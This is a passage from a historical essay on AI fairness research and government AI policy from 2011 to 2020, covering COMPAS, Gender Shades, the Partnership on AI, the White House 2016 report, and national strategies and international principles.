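FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of a group who are arrested again. PPV, Northpointe's measure, is the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct. FNR is the share of people arrested again whom the score had rated low risk, and FPR is the share of people not arrested again whom it had rated higher risk. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but a different *p*, their FPRs must differ.

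An example with two groups of 100 people shows why. In each group, the score rates as higher-risk 60 per cent of the people who will be arrested again, and 60 per cent of its higher-risk ratings are correct.

1. In the first group, 50 people will be arrested again, and the score catches 30 of them. For those 30 to make up 60 per cent of the higher-risk ratings, there must be 50 such ratings, 20 of them wrong. The other 50 people in the group therefore have a 40 per cent chance of a wrong rating.
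2. In the second group, 40 people will be arrested again, and the score catches 24. By the same reasoning there must be 40 higher-risk ratings, 16 of them wrong. Those 16 come from 60 people, so the chance of a wrong rating is only 27 per cent.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores that give probabilities. They set three conditions: a given score must correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group, people who will reoffend must have the same average score in each group, and so must people who will not. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and they can hold approximately only if one of these cases is close to true. The proof covers any way of assigning risk, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

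Chouldechova considered a simple policy of jailing defendants whom Northpointe's tool rated high risk and freeing those it rated low risk. On ProPublica's figures, a Black defendant who would not be arrested again would be 1.9 times as likely to go to jail as a white defendant in the same position. She found a racial gap in wrong ratings even among people with similar prior records who faced only minor charges. She still favoured keeping risk scores, which tend to predict better than professionals do, but thought courts might sometimes want to equalise error rates between racial groups.

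A court cannot use arithmetic to decide which kind of fairness it owes a defendant. The data also could not show who had committed crimes, because both sides counted arrests, which depend partly on where the police look. Anyone drafting a law that required scores to be "fair" would have had to choose between definitions, and any choice would have angered somebody.

American institutions mostly kept using the risk scores. In 2014 Attorney General Eric Holder had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them, but the commission had not done so when ProPublica published its analysis. In July 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to continue using COMPAS, with written warnings about its limits. At the end of 2018 Congress required federal prisons to use a similar system to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending.

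### Gender Shades

The other founding study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), had a much simpler result. It tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that label a face as male or female. Two existing collections of test photographs were unsuitable for comparing skin types because lighter-skinned people made up 80 per cent of one and 86 per cent of the other. The researchers built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a standard six-point scale.

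They ran the test in April and May 2017. The error rates were as follows.

| | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the first column might have thought all three products were fit for use. The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which were consistent and included many people of each skin type. They found much the same pattern. They had chosen pictures in which people faced the camera in reasonable light, and they expected worse results on ordinary photographs.

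The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Raji ran the test again in August 2018, Microsoft's gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, Face++'s from 33.7 to 3.6, and IBM's from 34.4 to 16.7. Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, were added to the test and had error rates of 31 and 22.5 per cent for darker-skinned women.

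That contrast suggests that public naming made a difference, though five companies are too few to prove it. Amazon disputed the result, saying that the researchers had used an out-of-date version of its software and that guessing someone's sex from a photograph is a different task from recognising who they are. The second point is correct, so Gender Shades is limited evidence about police use of face recognition. But in December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported differences in accuracy by race and sex in face recognition too.

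Legislators noticed this work quickly. In June 2019 Buolamwini (2019) cited both rounds of testing in written evidence to the science committee of the House of Representatives, and that year several American cities began to ban their own agencies from using face recognition. Even without a new law, publicity got the companies to fix the fault that the researchers had measured, but it could not settle whether the police should be using the technology.

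### What the conference papers were about

Much of the research that followed was more technical than these two studies. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the 224 papers and abstracts from the conference's first four years, 2018 to 2021. Fairness was a topic in 69 per cent of them, and accountability in 26 per cent. The accountability papers mostly proposed ways for companies to govern themselves, such as auditing tools and industry standards. The conference had been "largely silent" on regulation and its enforcement. Only about 10 per cent of the papers were classified as law, though legal and social research grew over the period. Of the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, 13 used ProPublica's COMPAS data.

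These findings suggest that researchers studying present harms had few laws ready for officials to adopt. The conference proceedings contained many more definitions of fairness than provisions that could go into a bill. Some researchers did make firm proposals, though. In 2017 AI Now called for public agencies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

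Companies also paid for some of this research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. It found that Google had sponsored all of the first three conferences, and Microsoft and Facebook two each. Sponsorship may have made researchers less critical or steered them towards technical fixes. But the first conference still published *Gender Shades*, which embarrassed Microsoft, where co-author Timnit Gebru worked by then.

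### The engineers' and companies' own forums

The IEEE, the largest professional association of engineers, started an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. More than a hundred volunteers helped write the first draft of its guidance, *Ethically Aligned Design*, which appeared that December. A second draft followed a year later and a full edition in 2019. The first draft addressed both sets of concerns, covering personal data, autonomous weapons and employment as well as the safety of machines more intelligent than people.

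The IEEE could not enforce the guidance, but it could write technical standards. The initiative led to a series of these, including one on algorithmic bias. Standards can gain legal force if a regulator or a contract refers to them, but they take years to write. The IEEE published the series' first general standard, on how to consider ethical values while designing a system, in 2021.

Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined the following January. The founding companies supplied money and research staff and shared the board equally with outsiders, including people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation and OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. The membership grew to more than 100 organisations, many of them charities and universities.

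The Partnership could publish research and recommend good practice, but it had no power over its members' products, and it said at the outset that it did not intend to lobby governments. It could still criticize how AI was used. In 2019 it set out ten requirements for risk scores in criminal justice and advised courts not to rely on tools that failed to meet them. Northpointe was not a member, and the Partnership's member companies had little to lose from this advice.

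Face recognition was harder for the Partnership, because some of its founders sold the technology. Access Now, a digital rights group, joined in 2019 and said in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. It resigned in October 2020, writing in its letter that civil society had a shrinking role in the Partnership and that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or get them to consult outside groups regularly. It also wanted a ban on face recognition and similar technology that enables mass surveillance. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) reported that the group thought the Partnership was unlikely ever to support one.

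The letter is one member's account, and most members stayed. But the difficulty it describes came from how the Partnership was set up. A body that needs agreement between the sellers of a product and the people who want to ban it will seldom recommend a ban. Critics who accused companies of "ethics washing" (using voluntary commitments to avoid regulation) could point to this arrangement, but the resignation does not show that companies founded the Partnership to avoid regulation.

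### The dispute over priorities

By 2016 some researchers who studied the harms of existing AI were openly criticising the attention that advanced AI received. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature* that October, Kate Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued that fears about the future were distracting people from the real risks of systems already in use.

The case for putting present harms first is strong. A wrong risk score or a false match can take away someone's freedom now. Researchers can measure the errors and check whether a remedy works, as they did with Gender Shades, and officials can build on existing laws against discrimination. Forecasts about machines that do not exist cannot be checked this way, and they can suit companies that would rather discuss a distant danger than the products they sell. Crawford also argued, in the *New York Times*,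 that the people most worried about superintelligence were mostly affluent white men, who had less to fear from biased software than others did.

Researchers concerned with advanced AI replied that a disaster on the scale they feared could be irreversible, so nobody could learn from the first mistake. Preparing might take decades, and there might be little warning. In a newspaper article in 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined an advanced alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. They thought people would not simply wait for it to arrive. Those whom a future system might harm cannot sue, protest or vote as people harmed by existing software can, which is a reason for somebody to work on their behalf even if the chance of disaster is small.

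Much of the disagreement is about how soon advanced AI might arrive and whether work on its risks competes for attention with work on AI already in use. Rapid progress since 2020 has weakened the view that advanced AI was too remote to plan for. But that progress has not helped people whom courts misjudged in 2016, and it does not show that the policies proposed in the 2010s would have worked.

### Attempts at reconciliation

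Several researchers tried to link near-term and long-term concerns about AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued that the two were connected because the rules and habits societies adopted for existing systems would affect how well they coped with later ones, and because some present problems could grow into much larger ones.

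In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because people used them to mean at least four different things: how advanced the technology is, how far ahead its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. These need not go together. Surveillance with face recognition, for instance, uses existing technology, but its political effects could be extreme and last for generations, so the label "near-term" fits the technology but perhaps not its consequences.

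Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas were more concerned with what the groups could do together. In *Bridging the gap* (2021) they borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. One person may want outside audits of AI systems to catch racial bias and another to catch dangerous behaviour, but both can vote for the same audit law without agreeing on which matters more. The approach works best for general powers, such as the power to require audits. It is less useful when a small budget can cover only one of the problems, or when one side wants a ban that the other considers a distraction.

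These proposals do not seem to have brought the research fields together, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found little contact between them. Studies of each community suggest some reasons. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how AI safety recruited through its own networks. Fairness researchers had a separate conference with its own reviewers and preferred datasets. Of the 54 people in this community who told Laufer and colleagues their political views, two thirds called themselves liberal and none conservative or libertarian. Only 60 of the 918 people invited answered the survey, so the exact share is unreliable, but a liberal leaning could have made it harder for the work to win over Republican legislators.

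### Did the split slow policy?

There is no well-documented case from the 2010s of an official giving the experts' disagreement as a reason to wait, or of one community blocking a bill that the other supported. This is only weak evidence that the disagreement did not slow policy, because ministers rarely write down why they left a subject alone.

The European Union is the best counterexample to the idea that a quarrel among researchers slowed AI policy. Its expert group on AI included both Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre on existential risk. The group published guidelines in 2019, and in 2021 the European Commission proposed a binding law. The United States moved more slowly on general legislation, but it differs from the EU in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the quarrel's effect.

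Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worry about AI catastrophe reduces worry about AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments took place after ChatGPT's release and did not test officials, whose time is more limited than the public's capacity for concern.

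The timing does not fit either, because the dispute was loudest in 2023, when governments were speeding up. Before the British government's summit on AI safety that November, trade unions and rights groups complained in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while a few large companies tried to shape the rules. In that case the dispute affected who took part and which risks came first on the agenda, but the summit went ahead.

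A shortage of legal proposals explains more of the slow uptake. Dafoe had no prescription to offer in 2017, and the fairness conference published little on regulation. AI Now was an exception. Its co-founder Meredith Whittaker joined the task force that New York City set up in 2018 to examine the city's use of automated decisions.

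## The official record: what governments and international bodies did from 2011 to 2020

Researchers had few draft laws to offer, but governments were already issuing statutes, reviews, strategies, orders to their own departments and statements of principle on AI. Few of these bound anyone outside government. A statute binds everyone it covers, while an executive order or ministerial directive binds officials. A strategy commits a ministry to little beyond the funding attached to it. An international body's recommendations are soft law, which is not legally binding.

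### Cars in Nevada, robots in Britain

In June 2011 the governor of Nevada signed Assembly Bill 511, which had passed by 36 votes to 6 in one chamber and 20 to 1 in the other. The law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write regulations allowing driverless cars on the highways, set safety and performance standards, and choose areas for testing, according to *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law* (Calo, 2011). The department also had to create a special endorsement on driving licences, as Stinnesbeck notes in a briefing for the state's legislators. The legislators also defined artificial intelligence, in terms that would cover a chess program, as the use of computers to let a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings" (Nevada Revised Statutes, *NRS 482A.020*, 2011).

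Nevada's legislature passed a binding law that mentioned AI by name in 2011, after what Popular Science's *Nevada Is the First State to Pass Driverless Car Legislation* (2011) called "a healthy dose of lobbying by Google". Calo knew of no law that had prohibited driverless cars, but the new law gave Google official permission and a known procedure. In May 2012 the department licensed one of Google's cars for testing.

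The British document from the same year had no legal force. In September 2010 two public research funders, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, invited experts to a retreat on robotics. The experts drafted five rules and seven "high-level messages", which the engineering funder published online in 2011 as the Principles of Robotics. Under these rules, people are responsible for what robots do, robots are products that should be safe, makers should not use a robot's appearance to deceive vulnerable users, and it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. A note from the University of Oxford describes the principles as guidance that was also meant to stimulate debate. They did stimulate debate, and five years later Bryson (2016) explained them to a workshop in Sheffield in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*.

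### The White House report of October 2016

The Obama administration was the first in the United States to examine AI as a single subject. Between 24 May and 7 July 2016, the White House's science office held five public workshops with universities and other partners, in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. More than 2,000 people attended the workshops, which covered law, uses of AI for the public good, future technology, safety and the economy. The office also asked for written comments and received 161. A new subcommittee had members from 20 departments and agencies, ranging from the CIA to the Social Security Administration. It then wrote the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which came out on 12 October.

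Most of the people who commented thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable "at this time". The Council agreed, and suggested a procedure for products, such as cars and aircraft, that regulators already covered:

1. Officials work out which risks AI adds to the product and which it removes.
2. They check whether the existing rules already deal with those risks.
3. If the rules fall short, they adapt them.
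4. If the new version would raise costs or delay useful inventions, they look for a way to reduce that burden without making the product less safe.

The Department of Transportation was already working this way. From 29 August 2016, a binding Federal Aviation Administration rule allowed businesses to fly drones weighing under 55 pounds in daylight, no higher than 400 feet, and within sight of a licensed operator. In September, the department took a milder approach to driverless cars, offering manufacturers a 15-point safety assessment as guidance and states a model policy. The difference reflects earlier law more than any view about AI. Commercial drones had previously needed special permission to fly, so the binding rule, like Nevada's, opened a market.

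The procedure depends on agencies understanding the technology, and the Council acknowledged that many did not. It wanted technical experts in senior posts wherever agencies wrote rules for AI products. Agencies started from uneven positions. In the Council's own comparison, the National Institutes of Health spent more than $30 billion a year on research and development, while the Department of Labor, which would have to deal with any loss of jobs, spent $14 million.

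The report had 23 recommendations, none of them binding. Two could have affected the risk scores that ProPublica had examined in May and that speakers at the workshops often brought up. The Council recommended that federal agencies using AI for important decisions about individuals take "extra care" that the systems were effective and fair. It also recommended that agencies giving grants to state and local governments for such systems review the terms, so that products bought with federal money came with evidence of fairness. Such a condition would have had force, because a county that wanted the money would have had to meet it. But the Council recommended only a review, and it did not say which kind of fairness the evidence should show.

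The British House of Commons science committee published a report on robotics and AI the same day. The committee also thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector.

### The passage on superintelligence

The Council dealt with long-term risk on the eighth page, in a chapter on the current state of AI. It described the fear that machines could design ever more intelligent machines until people lost control of them, and concluded that this should have "little impact on current policy". It reasoned that AI as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away, and that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The best preparation, it said, was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on the later ones.

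The argument depends mostly on its second step, which holds for research, testing and computer security because they are worth having whether or not very capable AI is on its way. The step fails for measures that make sense only if it is, such as a treaty against racing to build it. A government would have to start negotiating such a treaty years in advance, and would have wasted its effort if the fears were groundless. Whether the two sets of policies coincide therefore depends on how soon advanced AI will arrive.

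In the covering letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer wrote that it was "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence comparable to that of humans within 20 years, or by 2036. Further on, the Council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought such AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, since their dates are only four years apart. The Council considered the survey's predictions highly uncertain and pointed to a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss, but that finding is also a reason to doubt the covering letter's forecast.

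It also asked researchers which milestones would show that general AI was getting closer, and recommended that the subcommittee watch for them and report to senior officials. One was a robot that could do all the routine housework a person can. Another was "transfer learning", in which a system trained for one task applies what it has learned to others. The Council gave the example of a program that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn Chinese and French, or how to write poetry in Russian, much more quickly. By 2020 there was no such robot, but GPT-3 could translate and write verse without separate training for either.

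Ten years on, "very unlikely" looks much too confident, although the forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2036. A single model can now write software, do advanced mathematics and answer questions in most academic fields. Official terminology has changed even faster, though this is not evidence of what the machines can do. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using the old term in December.

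The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on advanced AI, called the Council's 2016 report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate and recommended research on long-term risks. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints parts of the written comments. Bostrom, for the Future of Humanity Institute, asked for work on four technical problems, including how to stop a system from resisting interruption. An official of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that people who feared rogue AI misunderstood what AI was. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, placed doomsday scenarios in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The main association of AI researchers described most of its profession as sceptical about superintelligence, but its response came closest to proposing a restriction. It said the government should consider whether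 to limit the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could supervise them.

MIRI chose these excerpts from a much longer file, so they are a poor guide to the balance of opinion. But they show that when the White House asked, one of the best-known groups concerned with advanced AI requested research funding and did not propose a law.

### The president and the Senate

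Obama had discussed AI at length with Joi Ito, the director of MIT's Media Lab, for the magazine *WIRED*. They met that August, according to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*. *WIRED* published the conversation on 12 October, according to MIT News, the same day as the White House report.

In the extracts in ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, Obama favoured a "relatively light touch" at first, with heavy spending on research, and somewhat more government involvement once a technology had matured. He compared AI with the space programme, which had once taken half a per cent of national income, or about $80 billion a year at 2016 prices. He guessed that the government was spending less than $1 billion on AI. (The Council's figure for unclassified research was $1.1 billion in 2015.)

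He took superintelligence less seriously. In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted, he said he had told his national security team not to worry "as much yet" about machines taking over the world, and to worry instead about hostile groups that might use AI to break into computer systems. He joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. He thought it somewhat prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, but believed that future generations would be able to see it coming and deal with it.

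The day after the interview appeared, Obama spoke at a science conference in Pittsburgh and mentioned AI only in passing (*Remarks at the White House Frontiers Conference at Carnegie Mellon University*, 2016). The $300 million in federal and private commitments he announced was for science and technology in general, including smarter cities, medicine and small satellites. Ten years later, Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reported that he wanted the party's candidates to offer a plan for AI safety and a response to lost jobs.

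A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 November 2016 that the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* called the first in Congress devoted solely to AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) promised a "broad overview" and listed witnesses from Microsoft, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and a cancer hospital. None came from a civil rights group or a trade union, although ProPublica had published its article on risk scores six months earlier.

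Cruz opened by warning that the United States could lose its lead to China, Russia or others, with consequences for national security. The fullest account of what followed is *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”*, from the Computing Research Association, which represents people funded partly by federal grants. By this account, the witnesses most often advised the senators to spend more on basic research. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon wanted to train a million high-school students for the industry. Greg Brockman of OpenAI compared AI to electronics in the vacuum-tube era, and asked for public contests to measure progress and for coordinated work on safety.

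Cruz also asked whether Elon Musk was right that AI researchers might be "summoning the demon". The panelists saw no imminent threat, and Moore called existing systems "idiot savants", but they all agreed it was time to start thinking about the danger. The senators seemed most interested in removing barriers to innovation. They heard no proposal for a new regulator or a general law.

By then Donald Trump had won the presidential election. The officials who had run the workshops left in January 2017, three months after making their recommendations, and the White House had no confirmed science adviser for nearly two years.

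### American orders and guidance, 2018 to 2020

In August 2018 Congress returned to AI as a matter of defence, using the annual defence authorisation act to create a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission was to recommend ways of advancing the technology for military and security needs. Although it was created by statute, its role was only advisory.

Trump signed the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 11 February 2019. He told agencies that fund research to make AI a priority in their budgets, open more federal data and computing power to researchers, and help train workers. The order brought no new money, which only Congress could provide. He also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to plan the government's part in setting technical standards, and the White House budget office the same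 time to tell agencies how to approach regulating AI.

The institute finished in August 2019. The budget office published a draft in January 2020 and the final memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, on 17 November 2020, about fifteen months late and two weeks after Trump had lost the 2020 election. It set out ten principles for agencies, including public participation, scientific integrity, fairness, transparency, safety, and weighing costs against benefits. Before writing a rule, agencies were to consider whether they needed one, or whether guidance, a pilot project or a voluntary standard would do. They were also to avoid holding AI to an impossibly high standard. The memorandum covered only "narrow" AI, built for particular tasks, and excluded general AI.

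The guidance required agencies to publish, by May 2021, plans listing their legal powers over AI and any rules they intended to make. In 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University found that 88 per cent of the agencies they examined had not produced one. Even a mandatory White House instruction achieved little without follow-up, and a new president had taken office four months before the plans were due.

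Trump signed another order in December 2020, on the government's own use of AI. Agencies had to list the AI systems they used and check them against a set of principles. Defence and intelligence agencies were largely exempt.

### National strategies and reviews

Canada announced the first comprehensive national AI strategy in its federal budget of March 2017. The government gave C$125 million over five years to CIFAR, a research organisation, which used it to recruit academics and support three institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Professors in Montreal and Toronto had contributed much to deep learning, and the government wanted them and their students to stay. A small part of the programme funded research on AI's effects on society, but the strategy placed no duties on companies.

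In April 2019 Canada's Treasury Board, which manages the civil service, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Before a federal department uses software to make or help make decisions about members of the public, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system on one of four levels, ranging from minor, easily reversed effects to grave, permanent ones. An outside expert must review any system on the second level or above, and a person must make the final decision on the two highest levels. The department must also tell people that it is using automation and explain decisions to them.

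This was among the most demanding official documents on AI in the world at the time, and it was mandatory for the departments it covered. It applied to systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, with an exception for national security. It did not cover provinces, police forces outside the federal government or private companies. The Treasury Board could issue it without a vote in Parliament because it was instructing its own civil servants.

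China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. It set goals for three dates:

| By | Position | Core AI industry, yearly output | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's leaders | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and world-leading in some fields | Over 400 billion yuan | First system of laws, ethical norms and safety assessment |
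| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws and norms |

The output figures are targets, not a budget. The plan left much of the spending to ministries, provinces and cities, though readers abroad often treated it as one central programme with vast sums behind it. Officials had strong career reasons to work towards its goals, but it gave citizens no rights and companies no legal duties. The last column lists dates for future AI laws, which few other governments included in a document mainly about growth.

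In Britain, the ministries for business and for digital affairs commissioned a review from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, the head of an AI company. *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, published in October 2017, made 18 recommendations on skills, access to data, research and the adoption of AI by businesses. Regulation was outside the review's remit. The government took up many of the recommendations in April 2018 in a "sector deal" with industry, worth up to £950 million in public and private money.

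A House of Lords select committee examined the subject more broadly. It took evidence from 57 witnesses, read 223 written submissions, and published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The committee proposed five principles for a voluntary code, including that AI should never have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. It thought a general AI law was inappropriate "at this stage" and preferred to leave the work to existing regulators, such as those for finance and health. The government had to reply to the committee but did not have to follow its recommendations.

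Other countries followed quickly. France promised €1.5 billion for AI in March 2018 and Germany €3 billion that November, and both governments' strategies discussed ethics as well as research and industry. The United Arab Emirates had appointed a minister for AI in 2017.

### From Takamatsu to the OECD principles

Japan was the first to raise the idea of common AI principles with other large economies. In April 2016 it hosted the G7's information technology ministers in Takamatsu, where its minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed eight principles for AI developers, including transparency, safety, privacy and the ability to control a system. The other ministers agreed to keep discussing them. In 2017 a Japanese expert panel added a ninth, on cooperation between systems, and stressed that the list was a draft for international discussion, not a proposal for regulation.

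The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined in this work and then produced a text of its own. Its path to adoption was short by diplomatic standards:

1. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on the digital economy decided to convene an expert group. It had more than 50 members, from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and charities.
2. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, in Paris, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in Dubai, and drafted the principles.
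3. Government delegates on the committee negotiated the final wording in March 2019.
4. The OECD's council adopted it on 22 May 2019 as a formal Recommendation. All 36 members accepted it, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

The first half of the Recommendation contains five principles for anyone who builds or operates AI: AI should benefit people and the planet; respect human rights, democratic values and fairness; be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results; be robust, secure and safe; and have someone accountable for it. The second half is for governments, which should invest in research, support shared data and other infrastructure, adapt their policies so that trustworthy AI can spread, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally.

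OECD members expect each other to make a serious effort to follow a Recommendation, and the organisation reports on their progress. The Trump administration disliked most international regulation, but it supported this Recommendation. That was easy to do because the principles were general enough to fit existing American policy and could not be enforced in court.

Japan chaired the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, in 2019. In June, the group's trade and digital economy ministers attached the OECD's text to their statement, and its leaders welcomed the text in Osaka later that month. The ministers "supported" the five principles but only took note of the advice to governments. Bryson, in a comment she added to her essay in 2023, pointed out that China had agreed only to the five principles. The United States and China had still endorsed the same principles on AI during their trade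 war, though neither had to change a law to do so.

### The Global Partnership, UNESCO and the Council of Europe

Canada and France also wanted a permanent body. In December 2018 they announced an international panel on AI and compared it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess the evidence for governments. American officials resisted, fearing it would lead to restrictions on innovation. In May 2020 they changed their minds and presented the project as a way for democracies to respond to China's use of AI.

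The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence began work on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members, including India, Japan, the European Union and the United States. China was not a member. The OECD provided the secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts. The experts formed working groups on responsible AI, data, the future of work, and innovation, and a smaller group studied AI and the pandemic. They could publish studies and run projects but had no authority over any government.

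UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, started later and involved far more countries. Its member states decided in November 2019 to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI. A group of 24 experts wrote the first draft in 2020, and the member states adopted the recommendation in 2021. Like the OECD's text, it is not legally binding. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and took no part in the vote.

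The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, was the international body most willing to consider binding law. Its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in courts in December 2018. In September 2019 its member governments set up a committee to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The committee concluded in December 2020 that it was, and four years later the work led to a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. The United Nations' talks on autonomous weapons had not produced a treaty by 2020.

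### The documents side by side

In the table, a dash means that the document brought no funding programme with it.

| Country or body | Document | Year | Lead ministry or body | Money | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Assembly Bill 511 | 2011 | Department of Motor Vehicles | – | Statute |
| United Kingdom | Principles of Robotics | 2011 | Research councils | – | None |
| Japan | Proposal to the G7 | 2016 | Internal affairs and communications | – | None |
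| United States | White House report | 2016 | White House science office | – | None |
| Canada | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | 2017 | Innovation, science and economic development | C$125 million | None for companies |
| China | New Generation AI Development Plan | 2017 | State Council, with the science ministry | No overall figure | Guides officials |
| United Kingdom | Hall and Pesenti's review | 2017 | Business and digital affairs | Up to £950 million, in the 2018 deal | None |
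| United Kingdom | House of Lords report | 2018 | Select committee | – | None, but the government had to reply |
| France | National strategy | 2018 | President's office and research ministry | €1.5 billion | None |
| Germany | National strategy | 2018 | Research, economy and labour | €3 billion | None |
| United States | Order on AI leadership | 2019 | White House science office | No new money | Binds agencies |
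| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | 2019 | Treasury Board | – | Binds federal departments |
| OECD | Recommendation on AI | 2019 | Digital economy committee | – | None |
| 15 founding members | Global Partnership on AI | 2020 | OECD secretariat | Canada and France funded the centres | None |
| United States | Guidance on regulating AI | 2020 | White House budget office | – | Binds agencies |

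Science and industry ministries led most of the national strategies, and most of the money went to research, training and companies. Governments did pay attention to AI as industrial policy. Canada funded its strategy a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and China released its plan four months later.

The binding documents did much less to restrain the makers of AI. Nevada's law gave them access to the roads, while the Canadian directive and the American orders applied only to public servants. The table leaves out some narrow duties on private firms. From January 2020, for example, employers in Illinois needed a job applicant's consent before using AI to analyse a video interview, and Chinese online services had to label audio and video faked with deep learning. Each of these rules covered a single use, and none set general safety or fairness requirements for AI.

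The White House in 2016 and the House of Lords in 2018 both considered general regulation and decided against it for the time being, so inattention does not explain that gap very well. American guidance in 2020 made regulation harder for agencies to choose. Officials who thought AI was immature and economically promising had a reason to wait, and the industry representatives they consulted mostly agreed. The European Commission reached a different conclusion after its expert group reported, and proposed the AI Act.

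## Theory and historical comparison: why policy might follow a technology late

Scholars have offered several explanations for why governments put off general rules on AI, some of which apply to any new technology. More than one can be true, but they lead to different expectations about the 2010s, so the record of those years can provide evidence against them.

| Explanation | How it would delay policy | What would count against it |
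|---|---|---|
| No focusing event | Without a sudden disaster or scandal, politicians attend to other problems | Incidents that led to no law, or laws that needed no incident |
| Distant harms | Politicians face elections every few years and put off dangers that may be decades away | Equally slow action on harms already happening |
| Pacing problem | The technology changes faster than legislatures can write rules | Slow action on AI that hardly changed |
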